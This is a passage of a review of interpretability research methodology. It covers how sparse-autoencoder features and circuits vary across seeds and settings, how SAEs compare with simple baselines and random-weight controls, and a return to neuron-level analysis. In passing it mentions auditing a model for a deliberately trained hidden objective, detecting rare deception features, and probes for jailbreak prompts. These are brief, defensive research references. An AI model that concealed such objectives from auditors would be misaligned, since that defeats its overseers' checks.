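Researchers commonly require a similarity of at least 0.7 to count two features as a match. For example, one dictionary might contain the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If each feature may match its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, (0, 1) has a match with similarity 0.8, but (1, 0) has none, so agreement is 50%. If the matching must be one-to-one, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, which pairs (1, 0) with (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) with (−0.8, 0.6). Both pairs have a similarity of 0.6, so agreement is zero.

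*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures. The first is the average similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour. The second is the share of features whose similarity to their nearest neighbour is at least 0.7. The third and strictest counts a feature only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same partner, with a similarity above 0.7 in both.

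In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles, so a similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees, is much closer than unrelated features would usually be. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether matched features also respond to the same text. In two of their three settings, the median correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the threshold seems to pick out the same feature.

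### How many features recur

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two TopK SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed for the starting weights differed. By the strict encoder-and-decoder test, 42% of the features appeared in both. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred with a second seed.

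Many of the features without a match had a clear meaning. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Using that description, a language model could predict with 86.5% accuracy where the feature was active. The most similar feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with just the second SAE would probably never have learned of the country-name feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of the features a model uses.

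The 30% figure does not apply to SAEs in general. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, and in earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, over 90% of features recurred between runs. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK may be less stable because its output jumps when one feature displaces another from the top k. The effect of dictionary size is the most worrying for practical work, because SAEs for large models can have millions of features.

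Lim and colleagues found an even stronger effect of k. They trained three SAEs per setting on Pythia 70M and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. About 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256. With k = 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. The model's activations have just 512 dimensions, so a description that uses 256 active features is barely sparse.

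Fixing the seed can hide all this, as it does in reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind started every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, from the same seed. Another group had matched features between layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared starting point. Archetypal SAEs are designed to make features more stable, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to shared starting weights.

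### What the unstable features are

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They took one SAE as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 had a match for each of its features. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Of the features, 52% were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest were in between.

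The reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next word depended mostly on the stable features. The researchers switched off random groups of stable features, then groups of unstable ones four times as large. Each unstable feature was active less than half as often, but the larger groups still had more activations in total. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the prediction, while removing the smaller groups of stable features clearly damaged both. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

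The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data made from 100 known features to show how this can happen. Eighty of the features pointed in varied directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE found the plane but divided it differently, as in the example with (1, 2).

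The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is good but incomplete. The unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the space's dimensions, so two such sets would overlap considerably by chance. But directions from one run described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own, which chance would not explain. The researchers acknowledge that some unstable features may have a different cause.

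These results are largely reassuring for someone studying how a model represents most ordinary text, but less so for someone checking a model for something rare. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. A feature for an unusual kind of deception might be active on very little text, and in both studies rarely active features were more often unstable. Removing such a feature would also hardly change the average prediction on web pages, even if it mattered a great deal in the one situation where it was active.

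Some of the instability comes from the design of the SAE. The table shows four of the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues tested on the same layer. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features | Variation reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
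| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU reconstructed as much as the second TopK version and had a third as many unstable features, although it used a few more features at a time. Longer training helped less. The unstable share of the TopK dictionary fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

### How much circuits vary

A typical circuit search starts with a trained model and pairs of prompts, such as one with a singular noun and one with a plural noun. For each connection between the model's components, researchers run the model on one prompt but replace the connection's value with the value it had on the other. The change in the model's answer is the connection's importance score. They average these scores over many pairs and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. The choice of prompts and settings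 can affect the result much as a random seed would.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a circuit is an estimate from a sample, yet researchers rarely report its uncertainty. They repeated the search for circuits on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three standard tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and completing a range of years with a later year. They used the bootstrap to make 100 new datasets from the original prompts.

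They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 have an index of 15/25 = 0.6. The index averaged 0.561 over the resampled datasets, equivalent to two circuits of equal size sharing about 72% of their connections. It averaged 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased ones, though the paraphrasing test left out the verb task. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 on resampled data as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

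Changing the settings had larger effects. On the task with years, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-trained Llama model, and another gave a circuit of 10. Only three connections appeared in both, for an index of 0.086. Yet the two circuits were about equally good at reproducing the model's answers, which they got wrong on 19% and 20% of prompts. On the name task, most of the circuits gave a different answer from the model on about 69% of prompts. That is too inaccurate for them to be accepted as explanations, so their instability matters less.

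Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated scores exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's score often varied between prompts by about half its average. With a common fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces such variation tenfold, so the average scores may still be fairly reliable, but a small error is enough to move a borderline connection across the cut-off. The researchers acknowledge that such connections may explain part of the instability and that a stable core may exist, since the Jaccard index counts all connections equally.

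These tests used only one trained copy of each model. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small model six times to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In one copy, recall depended on four attention heads (components that combine information from different words) in the first layer. Disabling them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while disabling four other heads in that layer had no effect. In the other five copies, the search that found these heads picked out heads in the last few layers. A change of layer is a real difference between copies, unlike a change in how heads are numbered within a layer, which is as arbitrary as the order of features in an SAE.

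The copies may still have had more in common than the search suggested. In a second copy, disabling the four late heads found by the search cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, but disabling the four first-layer heads found in the other copy cut it to 25%. Xu concludes that both copies use those first-layer heads. Without a test of random first-layer heads in the second copy, it is just as possible that disabling any four of them would have cut accuracy by a similar amount.

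### When the seed affects a control or a comparison

In the same paper, the result of a control also depended on the seed. Xu was studying induction, in which a model that has read "A B" earlier predicts B when A appears again. To show that particular attention heads were responsible, Xu compared the effect of disabling them with that of disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Disabling random heads should have little effect, but on Pythia 1B, one random choice raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%.

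After accuracy jumped in a random control, Xu repeated the control with eight other seeds. Accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Without the highest run, the average was about 5.1%, close to the original 4.05%. In further tests, Xu found no consistent mechanism. A researcher who used only the first seed could easily have built a theory on the jump, for example that the disabled heads normally suppress induction. On another model, OLMo 1B, the first seed was typical. Xu recommends at least five seeds whenever a random control has a large or unexpected effect.

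The same problem affects studies of how fine-tuning changes a model, because they usually compare the original with a single fine-tuned copy. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated fine-tuning runs differ. They recorded which SAE features were active together in Qwen3-1.7B and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They defined the distance between two versions of the model as one minus the Jaccard index of their links.

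Training on example answers moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from the original. Runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half as far. The training therefore had a real effect, but much of the difference measured in any single before-and-after comparison would not recur in another run. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called DPO, moved the model about as far from the original as the DPO runs were from each other. For a light version of the reinforcement learning method GRPO, the researchers could not distinguish the change from run-to-run variation, though they stress that this does not show that GRPO changed nothing.

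Chen and colleagues also calculated how strong the evidence from a few runs can be. If fine-tuning had no effect, the original model would be like one more run. With k fine-tuned runs, each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to stand apart from the rest, so the p-value can be no lower than 1/(k + 1). With four runs that minimum is 0.2, however large the difference. Comparing two training methods directly can give stronger evidence. All four runs trained on example answers moved further than all four DPO runs, and if the methods were equivalent, the probability of such a complete separation would be at most 1 in 35. Unlike the power calculation for reinforcement learning, these limits require no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

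Rebuilding the links on a different type of graphics processor moved them about as far as changing the seed did. An earlier version of the analysis, which mixed processor types, seemed to show that the effect of DPO grew with longer training, but the researchers withdrew that conclusion.

### When instability refutes a claim

Whether a changed result is a problem depends on what the researcher claimed.

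| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Changing this direction changes the model's behaviour in a certain way | The change has no such effect when others repeat it |
| These are the features the model uses | Another dictionary does equally well with different features |
| The model has no feature for this concept | An SAE with another seed finds one |
| Models trained this way solve the task with this circuit | A retrained model solves it with a different one |
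| Fine-tuning caused this change | Repeated fine-tuning runs differ from each other just as much |

If the Supreme Court feature is missing from a second SAE, the direction still exists in the model, and anyone can test what it does. The feature's absence therefore refutes the claim that either SAE has found everything, but not claims about that direction. Claims that a model lacks a feature are the most fragile, because an SAE trained with one new seed can find it.

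Sometimes the variation comes only from too little data, and a larger sample would settle which answer is right. In other cases, several answers fit equally well however much data there is, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data will bring two SAEs to the same features if training succeeds and all the best solutions share those features. If the best solutions differ, more data gives no such guarantee. The 8% of features that remained unstable after ten billion tokens suggest that GPT-2 has some ambiguity of this kind.

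Several descriptions can then be equally valid. A surveyor can measure a field along north and east or along its own edges and get the same area. Similarly, two dictionaries that divide a plane differently are equally good if they lead to the same predictions about what the model will do, including when someone changes its activations. In that case, a researcher should make claims about the plane, not about either set of directions.

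Two explanations can also give the same answer on the usual test even though only one describes what the model does. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt and so played no part in the models' normal answers. They then used a common method that searches for a direction whose change flips the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". When the hidden pathways caused abnormal activity in individual units, 81 to 100% of the method's successes on this task depended mainly on those pathways, so the method had found a way to control the answer without finding how the model normally produces it.

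The problem may be uncommon in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful changes showed signs of it. But about 30% did in one version of the search on Qwen2.5-7B, and the test can miss pathways whose individual units stay within their normal range. So when two circuits reproduce a model's answers equally well, as the circuits of 28 and 10 connections did, it is too early to call both valid. On new prompts, disabling the connections that appear in only one circuit would be a better test than comparing the circuits' scores.

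## Do interpretability methods beat simple baselines?

Researchers can compare an interpretability method with a simpler tool for the same task, or with a copy of the method in which some of the learned parts are random. The first comparison tests whether the method is useful, and the second tests whether a good score is evidence that it learned anything. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find real features but still detect a concept less accurately than a simple probe. It might also beat every other method on a metric where a partly random SAE would score nearly as well. SAEs have lost most of the published comparisons with simpler tools since 2025, although nearly all of those comparisons involved a concept the researchers had chosen in advance. Trained SAEs usually beat partly random ones, but the margin is small on some popular metrics.

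### Steering models and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs and other methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to identify which passages contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it has to change a model's activations so that the model works the concept into its answers. *AxBench* took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. Some test passages used a related word in a different sense.

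One of the simplest rivals, difference in means, takes the average activation over the passages with the concept and subtracts the average over those without it:

w = mean(h with concept) − mean(h without concept)

To detect the concept in a new passage, the researchers computed the dot product of w and the activation h. To steer the model, they replaced h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. They steered with SAEs the same way, using a feature's decoder direction as w, so the steering test compared two ways of choosing a direction.

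The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. The table shows averages over the models and layers.

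| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means beat the SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering the model, and asking the model to include the concept steered it far better than either method. The SAEs did steer better than the linear probe, another simple baseline. ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for detection and steering together, was the only method of changing activations that came close to LoRA. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1 and trained it on examples generated in much the same way as the test passages, while the SAEs came from the Gemma Scope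 collection and had not been trained for this test.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is only slightly better than the 0.914 for counting words, which requires no access to the model. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. They acknowledge that the results partly reflect the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

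In the audits of recommender systems, researchers who proposed new methods had neglected the older ones, but in AxBench the neglected method may have been the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a certain tag and inactive in others. After removing rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each site.

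On AxBench's steering test with the larger Gemma model, the features from several sites scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but prompting was still better. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, and the SAEs less than 0.2. The improvement also appeared at a layer Jørgensen and Hansen had not used while developing their method.

This result supports some SAE features, but not SAEs in general. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that best matched a tag, whereas Wu and colleagues had sampled from the whole list of labels. LoRA's score also came from the original concepts, not the new ones. Prompting improved with the new labels too, which suggests that these concepts were easier to work into an answer. Better labels still mattered, because the SAE features had been far behind prompting on the rating for whether an answer contained the concept, and with the new labels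 they nearly caught up. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

### Training probes on SAE features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained directly on a model's activations. They expected SAE features, as a dictionary of meaningful concepts, to help most when training data was scarce or flawed. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression,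 nearest neighbours and a small neural network, trained on the activations.

The audits often found studies choosing methods using test data. The researchers avoided this by picking the method with the best validation score for each task and then recording its test score. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when some methods score best on validation data by luck.

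Harder conditions did not give the SAE probes an advantage. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples and separately varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score did not meaningfully improve. When the researchers mislabeled some training examples, the SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression.

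In a final set of eight tasks, the test data differed in kind from the training data. For example, one probe learned to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was then tested on another language. Logistic regression was again better overall. In this example, the SAE probe did worse partly because one of its eight features responded to equipment in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms raised its score by 0.024.

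*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the study, says that promising results for SAEs repeatedly fooled the researchers. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard on the baseline. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025, in the test on harmful requests that led Google DeepMind to give SAEs a lower priority. Some requests contained jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, and probes built from a few SAE features did worse. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to pick up fewer accidental patterns than the linear probe.

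The baseline was nearly perfect, so this task could show that SAEs were worse but not that they were much better. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. But both researchers had helped develop Gemma Scope, so a bias against SAEs is unlikely. Other groups have continued to develop SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces a new version.

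### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Difference in means and linear probes need labelled examples of a known concept. An SAE does not, so it can suggest a concept the researcher had not thought of, such as the abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations that one SAE feature picked out. This matters because someone who wants to know whether a model has learned something undesirable may not know what to label. AxBench and the 113 probing tasks provide little evidence about this use of SAEs.

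A few earlier experiments favoured SAEs on related tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one in which SAE features helped find and remove a bias in a classifier. In another, SAEs were better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. Each experiment covered a single case, and the quality of the baselines varied.

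On the classifier task, deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Simple tools also exist for open-ended searches. In a 2025 exercise, researchers searched for a hidden objective that others had deliberately trained into a model. SAEs could help find it, but so could semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find some misleading patterns and wrong labels in their datasets, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results.

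The argument that simple baselines do not apply to unknown concepts is therefore true of supervised probes but not of reading or searching the data. A fairer test would give several teams the same amount of time to find an unknown flaw in the same model, and give only some of them an SAE. One or two such tests would not settle whether SAEs help, because teams differ in skill.

### SAEs with random parts

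In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data so that they knew which features an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, matching the data with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they tested BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, and Matryoshka, which arranges its features in a hierarchy.

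In the more realistic version of the data, some directions appeared far more often than others. The reconstructions from all four SAEs captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

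These experiments show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. The percentages may not carry over to real models, because the artificial data had unusually many active features. Their number was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% for the SAEs the researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B. But features in real models tend to occur together, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. On a separate artificial benchmark with related features, TopK again did best. The average similarity between a true feature and its nearest match was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on how many features could be active, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs.

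Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma-2-2B the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three partly frozen versions.

- In the frozen decoder version, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder, which decides when each feature is active, learns normally.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns normally.
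- In the frozen encoder version, random weights determine which inputs tend to activate each feature. The activation threshold and the directions are learned.

The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK, with 160 active features. In the probing test, a classifier uses the single most informative feature to recognise a concept. The editing test measures whether one fact about a subject can be changed without changing others. For example, a successful edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer for what language Parisians speak remains French.

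| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The researchers also measured how interpretable the features were. One language model described a feature after reading the passages that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and about 87% for the soft-frozen one.

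Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these figures take the best frozen version for each test, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all three. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

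Some of the scores also look closer than they are, because a useless method would score about 0.5 rather than zero. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the trained SAE was 0.22 above chance and the best frozen version 0.19. The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better. At a later layer of Gemma and in a Llama model, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so we can learn very little from the near-ties there.

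The researchers compared a trained SAE with a frozen version 30 times on each measure, across all the models and layers they tested in this way. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal, because each version had only three seeds.

The conclusion is also limited because some components could still learn. The interpretability test depends on which passages activate a feature, and the encoder determines those. In the soft-frozen version the encoder learned freely, so its 87% does not show that random features look meaningful. The frozen-encoder version is a better test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. That is still a substantial share for features whose activation patterns are largely random.

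The soft-frozen directions were also less random than they may seem. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature would almost never have a similarity of 0.8 or more to any random starting direction. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each soft-frozen feature could move a long way towards a true feature. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 maximum to about 0.31, the variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

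The experiment shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, since severely handicapped versions scored fairly close to ordinary SAEs. It does not show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design also train the three frozen versions and report the gap on each test. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so many research groups could do this.

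### SAEs trained on random networks

Korznikov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment from 2025, in which Heap and colleagues randomised the model instead of the SAE. Heap's team trained ordinary SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the SAEs still found features, although the transformers had learned nothing. Researchers often could not tell from the usual summary scores whether an SAE had picked up something the model learned in training. Metric learning researchers had the same problem with a clustering score on which untrained networks reached 81.

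SAEs may find interpretable features in random networks because the text itself has structure. A passage about football contains many football words, and much of that pattern carries over into a random network's activations. An SAE can then find a football feature even though the network does nothing useful with it. Features that respond to a single word or an obvious topic are therefore poor evidence about what a model has learned. More abstract features are better evidence. Some features from trained models did clearly depend on learned computation, but an average over thousands of features can hide the difference between them and features that only reflect the text.

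### Individual neurons as a baseline

Researchers could study a language model's own neurons instead of SAE features. Each layer of a transformer includes a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron computes one number from the current activations and adds a fixed direction, multiplied by that number, to the model's running state. These directions require no extra training, so neurons are an obvious baseline for SAEs.

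Most researchers had set neurons aside because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave this as its reason for looking for better units, citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AxBench did not include neurons, and direct comparisons with neurons were rare. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one from 2024, in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information.

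Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, so researchers can get a short list of active parts without an SAE. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence against neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started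 at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so they do not measure a single change. Cammarata calls the 90% preliminary and warns that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and readers might disagree about whether that is one job or three.

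*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. It makes the model more likely to say "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look like a mixture of unrelated topics. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact.

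Neurons also did fairly well on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen without labelled examples to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. The case for SAEs seemed strongest for this kind of auditing, so an SAE should now have to beat neurons at it, as well as keyword search.

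*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and simulated its activity from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

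They also found that the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relies on few neurons at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still much higher than the Qwen model's 7.8%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or piece of a word. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a person would have far more to read in a large model.

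## Which controls and corrections has interpretability adopted?

Interpretability researchers have had random controls for saliency maps since 2018 and for probes since 2019, and they still use them for those methods. The controls did not become standard for newer methods, so other researchers had to propose similar ones for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025 and 2026. Measures of uncertainty and tests that could refute an explanation are also far from universal, but researchers have corrected some specific mistakes quickly.

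### Saliency maps of random networks

The simplest saliency maps highlight each pixel by its gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Developers often judged new maps by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on anything the network had learned.

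The first test randomises the network's weights. A researcher computes the map for an image, replaces the top layer's weights with random ones, and computes the map again, then does the same for each layer below until no learned weights remain. At each stage, a rank correlation measures how similarly the new map and the original rank the pixels by importance. A random network can't recognise birds, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised one should change a lot.

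In the second test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that reflects the real relationship between images and labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Someone who saw a clear outline of a bird could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape, even if its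 weights were random.

Other maps gave mixed results. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird after randomising several blocks of layers, but the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when they accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the class.

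Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it describes the network's reasoning. Failing doesn't settle whether a map is bad, because the result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise each. A good map should highlight the object that determines the network's answer. Guided BackProp passed this version, as did plain gradients.

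Researchers kept using the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both to networks that locate objects in an image, and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes them among the ways to evaluate a map. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), in an appendix, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each apply the weight test to a new kind of map that the paper introduces. These examples show that the weight test has stayed in use for at least seven years, but not what share of papers include it.

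### Meaningless labels for probes

A probe can score well because it has learned the task from its own training examples, regardless of what the model's activations represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for this. The probes in the paper used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "singular noun".

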